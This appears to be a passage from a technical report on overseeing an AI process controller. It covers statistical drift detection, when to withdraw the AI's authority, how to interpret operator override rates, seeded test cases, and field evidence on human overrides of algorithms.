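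Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 cut-off on a million simulated datasets for each sample size. With ten bins and no real change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of cases with 50 readings and in under 1% with 100. When they simulated a real change with a true index of 0.1, the alarm rate was 55% with 50 readings but only 0.03% with 500, so collecting more data made an alarm less likely.

The alarms raised when nothing had changed are clearly false. Getting no alarm at 500 readings is harder to judge, because a true index of 0.1 is below the cut-off and more readings would only make the estimate more accurate. The lack of an alarm matters only if a change of that size harms the model, which the index doesn't measure.

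Small samples cause more false alarms when many variables are monitored. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, applied a cut-off of 0.2 to 14 variables from a census dataset for 30 simulated days without drift. With 50 readings a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 readings it raised one on about 12 days, and with 300 on none.

A better cut-off depends on the sample size. If nothing has changed, the PSI multiplied by the number of readings, n, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With four bins, the PSI exceeds about 7.8/n by chance 5% of the time.

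| Independent readings (n) | 5% cut-off for four bins | Is 0.23 above it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | No |
| 50 | 0.16 | Yes |
| 288 | 0.027 | Yes |

With 20 readings, the bins in the example would hold 8, 6, 4 and 2 instead of the expected five each. Chance alone would produce an index that large about one time in five.

The column produces 288 readings a day, but readings five minutes apart are not independent. If a day's readings carry as much information as 30 independent ones, the cut-off is 0.26 and an index of 0.23 is unremarkable. Engineers can avoid estimating the equivalent number of independent readings by calculating the index for each ordinary day in the baseline and setting the alarm at the level that only one day in 20 exceeded.

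*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) applies a similar idea to industrial data. The framework compares each new divergence with a growing record of past ones instead of using a fixed threshold. This suits a process that varies a lot, but if the record keeps absorbing new data, slow fouling can come to count as normal. The plant should therefore also keep a fixed baseline.

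### Two-sample distance tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of readings could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one sensor. For each value, it calculates the share of readings at or below that value in the baseline and in the new data, then reports the largest gap between the two shares.

In the feed example, 70% of the new readings fall in the two lowest bins, compared with 50% of the baseline, so the gap is 0.20. In practice, the test uses individual readings rather than bins. If the baseline is much larger than the new sample, the 5% cut-off is about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of independent new readings. The cut-off is therefore about 0.30 for 20 readings and 0.08 for 288.

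With enough data, this test raises alarms for trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe 100,000 bank customers among whom the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, low enough to reject stability at any usual level. Potgieter and colleagues suggest fixing a tolerable change in advance, such as five percentage points in any bin, and raising an alarm only when the data show a larger one.

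Another test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares all the sensors at once. It treats the readings from one moment as a single point and scores the similarity of pairs of points, from 1 for identical points to nearly 0 for very different ones. The distance between the baseline and the new data is:

MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between the two

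If the two sets have the same distribution, the distance is close to zero. To find a cut-off, software repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random and recalculates the distance.

MMD can detect an unfamiliar combination of readings even if each is normal on its own, but it may miss a change in one sensor if the others don't change. Singh shifted age, one of the 14 census variables, by up to 20 years. MMD with its default settings almost never detected the shift, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it on up to 90% of the affected days.

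*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses MMD to decide when to retrain a model that predicts quality in sintering, a process that fuses powder into solid lumps. The software replaces the reference data only after retraining the model, so it measures drift from the conditions the current model fits. It also requires more severe drift for the first few retrainings, which stops it from reacting to a passing disturbance.

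### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, automatically sets how much recent data to compare, whereas PSI and two-sample tests need someone to choose the amount. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) explains that ADWIN accepts any stream of numbers and adds each new number to a window. It then checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part with different averages. If so, it signals drift and discards the older part.

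The basic version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. For readings scaled from 0 to 1, ADWIN signals drift if the two averages differ by more than:

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of readings in the two parts, n is their total, and δ sets the sensitivity. With one day of readings in each part and δ at 0.01, ε is about 0.21. The average would have to move by about a fifth of the sensor's full range to exceed this limit, so practical versions use the variance of the data to set a tighter one.

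ADWIN's guarantees on false alarms and missed changes rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent readings, and a column's readings are not independent. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) reports long delays, false alarms and missed changes in preliminary tests of several such detectors, including ADWIN. Because ADWIN compares averages, it can also miss readings that become more erratic around the same average. After an alarm, the window holds only new data, so the column could stay in a bad state without triggering another alarm. Engineers therefore have to record the alarm and keep it open until they find the cause.

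Repeated tests on overlapping windows need careful calibration too. If one window passes, the next will probably pass as well, because it contains almost the same readings. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) shows that a fixed threshold therefore gives fewer false alarms than intended, which makes the detector less sensitive than it could be. Varying the threshold over time corrects this.

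### False alarms across 300 sensors

If a plant tests 300 sensors for drift every day, and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it can expect 300 × 0.01 = 3 false alarms a day. If the sensors are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Related sensors tend to raise false alarms together, which makes days without any more common, but the average is still three. Singh warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable alerts that come too often.

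The simplest remedy is again to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. Each sensor then gets 1%/300, or about 0.003%, and the plant has a false alarm on at most one day in 100. But in a one-sided test, a sensor's average then has to move by 4.0 standard errors instead of 2.3 to raise an alarm. The plant needs more than twice as many independent readings to detect the same change with 80% power.

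A single multivariate test, such as MMD, also gives one false alarm in 100 days at a 1% rate, but it can miss a fault in one sensor and does not show engineers where to look. A plant can run one test for the whole column and separate, corrected tests for the few sensors that matter most.

Engineers can find those sensors by multiplying the change in each reading by how much the AI's output changes per unit of that reading. Suppose the feed becomes 2°C warmer and the AI changes the steam by 0.05 tonnes an hour for each degree. The steam setting then moves by 0.1 tonnes an hour, which is 1% of the usual 10 and half the column's tolerance. If the outdoor temperature rises by 15°C but the AI changes the steam by only 0.001 tonnes an hour for each degree, the setting moves by 0.015 tonnes an hour and engineers can respond to the alarm later.

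This weighting reflects what the AI uses, which may not be what it should use. An AI trained only in cool weather may have learned to ignore the outdoor temperature, although a heatwave would reduce the column's cooling. Engineers should therefore keep some sensors on the list based on their own knowledge of the process.

### Estimating harm without laboratory results

Newer methods try to estimate whether a change in the inputs has made the model's predictions worse, without knowing the right answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. The second model only needs to separate the cases with the largest errors from those with the smallest, not predict the size of each error. But this ability may also fail if conditions change, and without the right answers nobody can be sure that the alarm is reliable.

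Disagreement between models offers another clue. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, built a method called D3M, which works in three steps:

1. Train a model whose last layer represents a range of plausible answers, so that software can draw many slightly different versions of it.
2. On baseline data, measure how often each version disagrees with the main model and record the highest rate. Repeat this on many samples to find the normal range.
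3. Calculate the highest rate on new data, and raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the baseline values.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets in which a real shift had made a model less accurate. With 50 new cases, it detected the decline 69% of the time for heart-disease records, 74% for everyday images and 99% for tissue images. With ten cases, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. In hospital records where the data had changed over time but accuracy had hardly fallen, it raised few false alarms.

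D3M relies on plausible versions of a model disagreeing more when the model is failing, so it raises no alarm if they all make the same mistake. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease at 50 cases. It is designed for models that sort cases into classes, so a plant would have to adapt it, for example by counting a disagreement whenever two versions' steam settings differ by more than 2%.

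In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) first separate real changes in the population from faults in the data, since either can cause the same shift. They then reproduce the observed change on baseline data for which they already know the right answers. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved their estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

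Engineers could estimate the AI's error rate under each explanation for the column's 2°C rise. To model a hotter column, they would give more weight to the hotter days in the baseline and recalculate the error rate. To model a sensor that reads too high, they would add 2°C to its baseline readings, rerun the AI and compare its settings with the known right ones. If the first calculation gave an error rate of 1.2% and the second gave 9%, the engineers would know that checking the sensor was urgent before any new laboratory result arrived.

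None of these methods can detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and the corroded trays may be such a case. Zhang and colleagues add that label-free guarantees depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor that uses the true answers with one that uses only the inputs. The first adapts to mild input drift but still raises an alarm if the model's errors become unusual. If the alarm comes while the inputs look normal, the likely cause is concept drift. In the case of corroded trays, this would direct engineers to the equipment instead of the feed. The method still depends on laboratory results for the true answers.

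There is little evidence from industry. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that the start of drift in real data is usually unknown, so researchers rely on artificial drift and cannot be sure that their results apply to real data. Zong and colleagues came closer to plant conditions with a method that corrects a soft sensor after a change. It uses a language model to infer the likely cause from shift logs and maintenance records, and it returns to the original soft sensor if the evidence is weak.

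The correction reduced errors in the hidden-drift scenarios by about 20%, but errors were still hundreds of times higher than normal. When the researchers added the method's parts one at a time, delayed measurements of the right answer accounted for more than half of the improvement. The language model's reading of the logs accounted for about 3%, even though the method was designed to use written records.

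### What drift alone justifies

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that recent methods for detecting harmful shift do not specify an operational response. Plant staff have to decide how to respond to each alarm, and the cause of the drift is a better guide than its size. A planned switch to a feed that the AI has handled well before does not require reducing the AI's authority.

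If the cause of the drift is unknown but the readings are still within the range of the training data, closer checking is usually enough. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, doubling the daily checks from 20 to 40 cuts the time needed to detect the change from four days to two. A laboratory may manage the extra checks for a week even if it could not do so all year.

Narrower limits make sense when the readings approach the edge of the training data, or when a mistake during those two days would be expensive. If the AI can normally set the steam between 8 and 12 tonnes an hour, the plant could restrict it to 9.5 to 10.5 and leave settings outside that range to the operator. But a heavier feed may need 11 tonnes, so engineers should lift or revise the restriction once they have enough laboratory results.

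In two situations, drift can justify withdrawing the AI's authority before any errors appear. In one, engineers confirm that a sensor with a large effect on the AI's output has failed, so the AI is working from false information. In the other, the column has entered a state that the training data do not cover, so the AI's good record is weak evidence of how it will perform there. The plant may need to withdraw only part of the AI's authority, such as control of the steam but not the reflux.

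Before either withdrawal, the operator has to check that the fallback would work better than the AI. A conventional controller may use the same faulty sensor, or its own model may not fit the new state. If either is true, the operator should run the affected part of the column by hand.

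## What an override rate measures

Operators can notice things that drift software cannot, such as the sound of a failing pump. But the override rate depends on the operators as well as the AI, so engineers have to separate the two effects before they can interpret it.

### Forms of override

An operator can override an AI without pressing a "reject" button. In its guidance to banks on financial models, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) counts it as an override whenever expert users have "ignored, altered, or reversed" a model's output. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks interventions by mental effort. Pausing an automated process takes little effort, taking over the controls takes more, and temporarily changing the data or thresholds behind the AI's decisions takes more still.

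| Form of override | Example on the column | What a simple event log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recommendation | The operator declines to raise the steam to 10.3 tonnes an hour | A rejection at level 3, but often nothing at level 2, where the operator just doesn't enter the change |
| Changing a value | The operator enters 10.0 instead of 10.3 | The new set point, perhaps without the one the AI proposed |
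| Narrowing the limits | The operator restricts the steam to between 9.5 and 10.5 | One change of configuration, however many later settings it cuts off |
| Changing an input | The operator replaces a doubtful analyser reading with a typed value | A data correction |
| Switching to manual | The operator sets the steam by hand for two hours | One change of mode, although it stops 24 adjustments |

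The easiest overrides to miss are ignored recommendations, narrower limits and changed inputs. Herrmann gives the example of a driver who, without touching the controls, makes a self-parking car turn sooner by standing between it and a tree. In its 2017 guidelines on credit models, the European Banking Authority (EBA) tells banks to monitor overrides of a model's inputs as well as its outputs.

Switching to manual can distort the rate most. Suppose one operator rejects all 24 of the AI's steam adjustments over two hours, while another switches to manual for the same period. If neither intervenes again that day, the first operator's override rate is 24/288, or 8.3%. The second operator's switch counts as one override against the 264 adjustments the AI could still make, a rate of 0.4%. Both operators prevented the AI from adjusting the steam for two hours, so the plant should report the hours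 in manual alongside the override rate.

A more complete log would store two settings for every five-minute interval: the one the AI calculated before any limit applied and the one the column received. Software could find overrides by comparing the two. At level 2 it would need a rule for slow responses, such as treating a recommendation as accepted if the operator enters it within ten minutes.

### Why rates at different authority levels are not comparable

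How much effort it takes to disagree with the AI depends on its authority level. At level 2, the operator can disregard a recommendation by doing nothing, while following it takes work. At level 3, approving and rejecting may take one click each. At level 4, the adjustment goes ahead unless the operator notices it, decides it is wrong and steps in, perhaps after the steam valve has moved.

Suppose the operators would disagree with 5% of the AI's adjustments to the column if they considered every one. At level 3, they would reject about 14 a day. If the plant then raised the AI to level 4 and the operators looked at only half of its adjustments, they would stop about seven a day. The override rate would fall from 5% to 2.5% although neither the AI nor the column had changed.

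If the plant withdraws authority by moving the AI from level 4 back to level 3, operators have to consider each adjustment again, and the override rate will probably rise even if the AI is no worse than before. The plant therefore needs a separate baseline for each level.

The rate can also change within a level. At level 3, an operator on the column receives 144 requests for approval per shift. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, argues that operators who must approve every minor change start approving by reflex. This is the opinion of a software vendor's co-founder, unsupported by measurements, but the article usefully suggests tracking how long people take over the cases they receive. If an operator approves dozens of steam settings within a second of each request, a low override rate is weak evidence that the settings were right.

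The plant also has to decide how to count requests that expire without an answer. If it counts them as overrides, a shift that was too busy to respond will look like one that often disagreed with the AI.

### The override formula

Three quantities determine the override rate, O: the AI's error rate, e; the share of its errors that operators override, d; and the share of its sound actions that they override, f.

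Errors make up a share e of all actions, so the errors that operators catch make up e × d. Sound actions make up the remaining 1 − e, and operators override a share f of those. Adding the two gives:

O = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The errors that operators miss make up e × (1 − d) of all actions.

Suppose the column's AI has an error rate of 2%. The operators catch 60% of the errors and override 3% of the sound adjustments. The override rate is then:

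O = 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0120 + 0.0294 = 4.1%

An override rate of 0.0414 comes to about 12 overrides a day, of which only three or four stop an error. The share of overrides that are right is 0.0120/0.0414, or 29%. Sound adjustments outnumber errors 49 to one, so overriding even a small share of them produces most of the overrides.

Now suppose the error rate doubles to 4% while the operators become less attentive, catching only 30% of the errors and overriding only 1% of the sound adjustments.

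| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | 2% | 4% |
| Share of errors caught, d | 60% | 30% |
| Share of sound actions overridden, f | 3% | 1% |
| **Override rate, O** | **4.1%** | **2.2%** |
| Share of overrides that are right | 29% | 56% |
| **Uncaught errors, as a share of all actions** | **0.8%** | **2.8%** |
| Uncaught errors per day | about 2 | about 8 |

More than three times as many errors now reach the column, even though the override figures look better. The override rate has almost halved, and engineers who reviewed the overrides would find that a much larger share were right.

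The override rate would be a good early warning if operators always behaved the same way. With d and f fixed, each one-percentage-point rise in the error rate raises the override rate by d − f, which is 0.57 points here. When the error rate goes from 1% to 2%, the override rate goes from about 3.6% to 4.1%. Under the same assumptions as the 790-check calculation for laboratory results, detecting this rise takes about 6,900 adjustments. The column makes that many in 24 days, while the laboratory checks take 40 days.

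However, the override rate would rise just as much if the AI stayed the same and f went from 3% to 3.6%. A new supervisor who asked every shift to be a little more careful could cause that. In the extreme case where operators override at random, d equals f, so the formula reduces to O = f and the override rate contains no information about errors.

### Separating the terms

Analysts can use reason codes to exclude overrides that don't reflect a judgement about the AI, such as a switch to manual for planned maintenance or a test. An operator may also reject the AI's output without having concluded that it is wrong. Herrmann describes a plant operator who ignores a warning to replace a pump, with a spare ready, to find out whether the prediction is reliable.

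The EBA advises banks to offer a predefined list of reasons wherever possible, and to record the date of each override, who made it and who approved it. A list for the column might contain "wrong setting", "suspect sensor", "planned work", "testing the AI" and "other". Suppose three of the 12 daily overrides are for planned work and the AI's settings were sound each time. If engineers exclude those three, f falls from 3% to about 2%, and the share of overrides that are right rises from 29% to 39%.

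A reason code records what the operator believed, so engineers still have to check whether the AI's setting was wrong. They can review one random sample of overrides and another of accepted actions. If v is the share of overrides that stopped an error, and m is the share of accepted actions that were errors, then:

e = O·v + (1 − O)·m

d = O·v / e

f = O·(1 − v) / (1 − e)

In the first example, O is 4.14%, v is 29% and m is 0.83%. Caught errors make up 1.2% of all actions and uncaught errors 0.8%, so e is 2%. Dividing 1.2% by 2% gives a d of 60%, and f is 3%.

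Engineers can review all 12 overrides a day, using a model of the column to estimate what each rejected setting would have done. Errors among the accepted actions are much harder to measure because they are rare. If engineers ran 600 random laboratory checks of accepted adjustments over 30 days, they would find about five errors, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 1.9%. Even if they knew v exactly, d could be anywhere from 39% to 82%, so a month of checks would not show whether the operators were catching most of the AI's errors.

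Engineers should also compare the operator's setting with the AI's. Suppose the column needs 10.0 tonnes of steam an hour, the AI chooses 10.3 and the operator changes it to 9.6. The operator was right to reject the AI's setting, which was 3% too high, but the replacement was 4% too low. The override counts towards d even though it made the result worse. For this reason, the EBA asks banks to compare a model's performance before and after overrides. The next section covers field studies that have made such comparisons.

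### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a recommendation that engineers know is wrong and insert safely to test whether operators catch it. With seeded cases, engineers can measure d without waiting for the AI to make a mistake or for a laboratory to find it.

Airports have long used this approach in baggage screening. Real weapons are so rare that an airport could wait years to learn how often its screeners miss one. Software therefore inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray picture of a passenger's real bag, a technique called threat image projection. The software records a hit if the screener reports the threat and a miss if the screener lets the bag pass, and a message tells the screener that the image was artificial. The tests also give screeners practice and a reason to keep looking.

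At level 3, the column's software could insert one seeded case per twelve-hour shift, or two a day. If operators caught 24 of 40 cases over 20 days, engineers would estimate d at 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 75%, which is narrower than the range from 600 laboratory checks. Engineers would need about 16 seeded cases, or eight days, to detect a fall in d from 60% to 30%.

The estimate is useful only if the seeded cases are about as hard to spot as the AI's real errors. Almost any operator would reject a steam setting 30% above the previous one, but the AI's real errors may be only 3% too high. Engineers can create realistic cases by shifting the AI's current recommendation by the same amount and in the same direction as errors they have found in past laboratory checks.

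They also have to measure f at the same time, because an operator who rejects every recommendation will catch every seeded case. If managers punish people for missing tests, operators may protect themselves by rejecting more sound adjustments. It is fairer, and probably gives better data, to tell operators that tests take place and to use the results to judge the arrangement as a whole.

Seeding is riskier in a plant than at an airport. At an airport, the artificial image does not change the contents of the bag, which can wait on the belt while the screener reads the message. In a plant, the column keeps running during the test, and a wrong steam setting would affect the product if it reached the valve.

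Level 3 is the safest level for seeding because an approved setting passes through the software before it reaches the valve. If the operator approves a seeded setting, the software can discard it, reveal the test and present the AI's real recommendation. At level 2, the operator enters changes by hand, so the software has to ask for a decision and reveal the test before the operator types anything.

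At level 4, the plant cannot safely test on the live column whether operators would stop a wrong action. It would have to carry out the action or show operators one that was not happening. An operator who believed a false display of rising steam might cut the steam by hand and disturb a healthy column. The plant can run the test in a simulator or move the AI to level 3 for a few days, but operators may be more alert under those conditions than during a quiet night at level 4, which would make the estimate of d too high.

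Some precautions apply at every level:

- The software should never falsify a sensor reading or an alarm, because operators rely on both to keep the plant safe.
- It should insert no cases during startups, alarms or equipment faults, when a distraction could be dangerous.
- Each seeded setting should be one that the column could tolerate for five minutes, in case the software fails to block it.
- If the operator does not respond within a minute or so, the software should cancel the test and show the real recommendation.
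- The log should label every seeded case so that engineers can exclude it from the error rate, the override rate and any data they use to retrain the AI.

### Disengagement reports in California

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report each year how often the autonomous mode had disengaged, and why. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished these reports in April 2026. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights" because they combined responses to failures with voluntary and routine takeovers. In terms of the formula, the DMV could not separate e·d from (1 − e)·f. The industry had opposed expanding disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety.

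The old definition was narrower than this criticism suggests. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a disengagement meant that the technology had detected a failure or that safe operation required someone to deactivate it. But a test driver may have only a second or two to decide whether to take over. A cautious driver will sometimes take over from a car that would have continued safely, so even honest reports under this definition would include some cases where the car's actions were sound.

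Under the new rules, companies testing with a driver report each time the driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The monthly reports give the time, place and cause of each failure. The listed causes include software, hardware, weather and construction. Companies also report the miles driven in autonomous mode, so the DMV can calculate a rate.

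For driverless cars, companies report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. Previously, the DMV learned of these incidents only from social media and news reports, according to the Assembly. Driverless cars drove nearly half of the nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, so a measure based on test drivers' reactions could not have covered those miles.

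The new definition of a system failure should exclude most takeovers that happened while the car was driving well, but the count still depends on d, because a failure the test driver doesn't notice produces no takeover to report. The company also has to decide whether each takeover was a response to a failure or only a precaution. Some precautionary takeovers will have prevented a real error, and these no longer appear in the figures. It is also unclear whether a bad decision by software that is otherwise working would count as a malfunction.

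During testing, companies must also report immobilisations and hard braking, which do not depend on a driver's opinion of the software. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, citing evidence that they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. That evidence did not depend on a driver's opinion either.

A plant can keep its full override log and have someone outside the shift classify each entry later, so that the precautionary cases are not lost. It can also count events that do not depend on the operator's judgement, such as product outside its specification or pressure close to a shutdown threshold.

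### Override rates in bank supervision

In its 2011 guidance, the OCC told US banks to examine the reasons for model overrides and track how well they performed. It also warned that a model often needs revision or redevelopment if users override it at a high rate or if their overrides consistently improve the results.

The second condition is the stronger evidence. In the first example, most of the 12 daily overrides rejected sound settings, so the high rate reflected the operators' caution more than the AI's errors. If the operators' settings had consistently proved better than the AI's, caution alone could not have explained the high rate.

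In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance with a text issued jointly by three US bank regulators. That text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. It still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and considering changes if performance falls outside the bank's own thresholds. It also describes user feedback as a source of improvements.

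The regulators did not explain the omission, so unlike California's decision on disengagements, it is not a rejection of override rates. The new guidance states general principles, sets no enforceable standards, and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

Under the EBA's more specific 2017 guidelines, each bank should set a maximum acceptable override rate for every model and act if the rate exceeds it. The consultancy Iason reports that the EBA has proposed reviewing its guidelines from this period.

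A maximum override rate alone would not protect the column. With a 5% limit, neither of the two worked examples would raise an alarm, and the more dangerous one, at 2.2%, would look safer. The plant could also set a minimum, for example 2.5% if the rate had been near 4% for months. If the rate fell below that minimum, engineers would run extra seeded cases and laboratory checks to find out whether the AI had improved or the operators were missing more of its errors.

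## Field evidence on whether operators override the right things

A company can test whether its employees' overrides help by carrying out a random selection of them, ignoring the rest and comparing the results. Retailers have done this with hundreds of thousands of products. A plant could hardly do the same, because ignoring an operator who has seen a real danger might cause an accident. Much of the evidence on overrides therefore comes from shops, courts and software, and engineers must judge how much of it applies to a plant.

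### Overrides in shops

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a car-parts retailer whose software selected underperforming products to remove from its stores. The buyers had been rejecting more than half of the software's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The retailer randomly assigned stores to either follow or ignore the buyers' overrides for 12 months, covering more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

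Overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. The software had no sales history for new products, but buyers talk to the parts manufacturers, who learn early which parts are selling because they supply the dealers that do warranty repairs.

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets each product's discount separately for every country. Managers can override it only by lowering the price further, and they choose one discount for all countries. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments there. The first covered 32,897 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the less promising half of the overrides, based on the company's comparison of expected profit margins at the manager's and the algorithm's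 prices.

The company blocked the overrides for randomly chosen groups of these products, without telling the managers. Prices rose by 30% and sales fell by 65%, yet profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is hard to interpret because some of the products were losing money at the managers' prices.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and the company blocked good and bad overrides alike. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the more promising half of the overrides reduced profit. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando. The experiment was also too short to show the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of a season.

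Zalando's forecasts could thus help separate better overrides from worse ones in advance. Engineers could similarly use a model of the column to estimate what each override will cost. If the estimate is high, they can ask the operator for an explanation, but they should not block the override, because the operator may be reacting to something the model leaves out.

### What the better overrides had in common

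*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that went into the stocking software. Their changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. Neither car-parts experiment directly compared overriding an input with overriding the final decision, so it is uncertain whether this difference explains the better result.

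Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix gives figures for 17,476 products and 24 merchants. For the 521 products in their growth stage, the average squared error of the forecast was about 60% lower with the merchants' changes. For established products, the error was almost the same with or without the changes.

The override rate was a poor indicator of whether overrides helped. Among established products, merchants changed the forecast for 82% of the high earners and 79% of the low earners. The changes raised profit for the high earners but had no significant effect on profit for the low earners.

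The appendix also derives a condition for overrides to improve accuracy. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the change that a person makes. The variance of the error after the change is:

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The changes add their own variance, var(η), so they reduce the total only if they offset the algorithm's errors enough that cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η). The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

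Suppose the AI's steam settings on the column have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 tonnes an hour, and the operators' changes have the same standard deviation. The changes help only if their correlation with the errors is below −0.5. If the changes are twice as large, they do not help even when they are exactly proportional and opposite to the errors, because they overshoot by as much as the AI was wrong.

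People sometimes override software because it leaves out one of their goals. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2010) used records of orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 item-store combinations at five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. They seemed to be allowing for in-store handling costs and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the automated system left out.

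The researchers had no experiment to confirm the managers' reasons, but they built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did while keeping stock at similar levels. If operators keep overriding the column's AI for the same good reason, engineers may be able to change the software to account for it.

People do not always use extra information well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm.

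NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that the better and weaker judges had similar years of experience. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on relevant facts the algorithm did not use, such as substance abuse, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race. The weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The study covered only 62 judges, as *Man and machine* (2026) points out, so the better group had about six members.

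After a shutdown elsewhere in the plant, operators might similarly become more cautious and override the column's AI more often for several days. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2024) found that professional forecasters also seemed to respond to irrelevant cues, and found only weak evidence that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

### AI support in simulated control rooms

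Simulated control rooms are closer to a real plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) asked 47 chemical engineering graduate students to run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the student had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. All the students had on-screen procedures. About half also had an AI panel that named the likely cause of the problem and recommended actions, including exact control settings.

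The students with AI support reacted and recovered faster, followed the operating procedures more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about equally severe in both groups. When a further fault set off a flood of alarms, the AI group's accuracy fell and its reported workload rose.

The AI group also scored lower on situational awareness questionnaires, although the paper's abstract mentions an improvement. Eye-tracking during the critical alarms showed that these students focused more on the AI's suggestions than on the written procedures. The study had 47 participants and dozens of measures, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

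Abbas and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system for abnormal conditions at a nuclear power plant. The system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%.

In the formaldehyde experiment, Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommendations as optimal, so any student who departed from them was wrong by definition. The experiment can therefore show how much good advice helps, but not whether operators would notice bad advice. To test that, a plant would have to include wrong recommendations in the simulation, as with seeded cases.

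### When people accept wrong output

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias means following its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Both reduce the share of errors that operators catch.

Operators may be especially likely to miss the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If the column's operators do the same, an average catch rate will hide the problem, so engineers should seed errors of several sizes and calculate a catch rate for each.

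People may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail judges' decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake that the algorithm had recommended.

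The additional lenient decisions were not necessarily wrong, but a plant could create the same incentive if it asked operators to explain every override but no approvals. Asking them to explain a small random sample of approvals too would reduce this imbalance.

The same person can rely on an algorithm too much in one case and too little in another. *Management Science*'s *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three demand-prediction experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025). Participants tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful information of their own.

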